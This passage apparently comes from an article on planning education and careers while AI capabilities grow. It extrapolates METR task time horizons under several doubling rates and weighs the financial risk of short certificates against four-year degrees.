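Even without a crowd, long training is hard to plan because AI changes so much while the student is still learning. AI's time horizon on METR's tasks is now up to 27 hours and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Five years is 60 months, so at that pace there would be

60 / 3.6 = 16.7

or about 17 doublings before the end of 2031. The table shows how far the result depends on the pace, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

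| Horizons double every | Doublings in five years | Horizon in late 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 16.7 | About 1,400 years of work |
| 12 months | 5 | About 5 months of work |
| 24 months | 2.5 | Nearly 4 weeks of work |

The first row isn't a sensible forecast, because nobody could test a model on a task that long and something would probably slow the trend first. The last row is more useful. Even if progress became almost seven times slower than it is now, models would still go from tasks of a few days to tasks of nearly a month. A list of the office tasks that AI can't do in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to which ones will need a person in 2031.

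METR tests mostly software tasks, so its time horizons are an even weaker guide to plumbing or nursing. The future of those jobs depends on how fast robots improve and whether people accept them. Hinton did not specify how long his "long time" is, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

Universities have the same difficulty. Dartmouth College first planned a bigger building for computer science in 2018. The number of students declaring the major peaked in 2021, and the building opened in 2022. By 2026, the number declaring the major had fallen 19 percent.

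Students can't know which forecast is right, but they can compare how much they would lose by choosing wrong. A student who takes a one-year certificate at a public college risks a few thousand dollars and a year. One who borrows for a four-year degree risks far more, unless they can change subject halfway without starting again. But other people can complete short training just as quickly, so any advantage it gives may not last.
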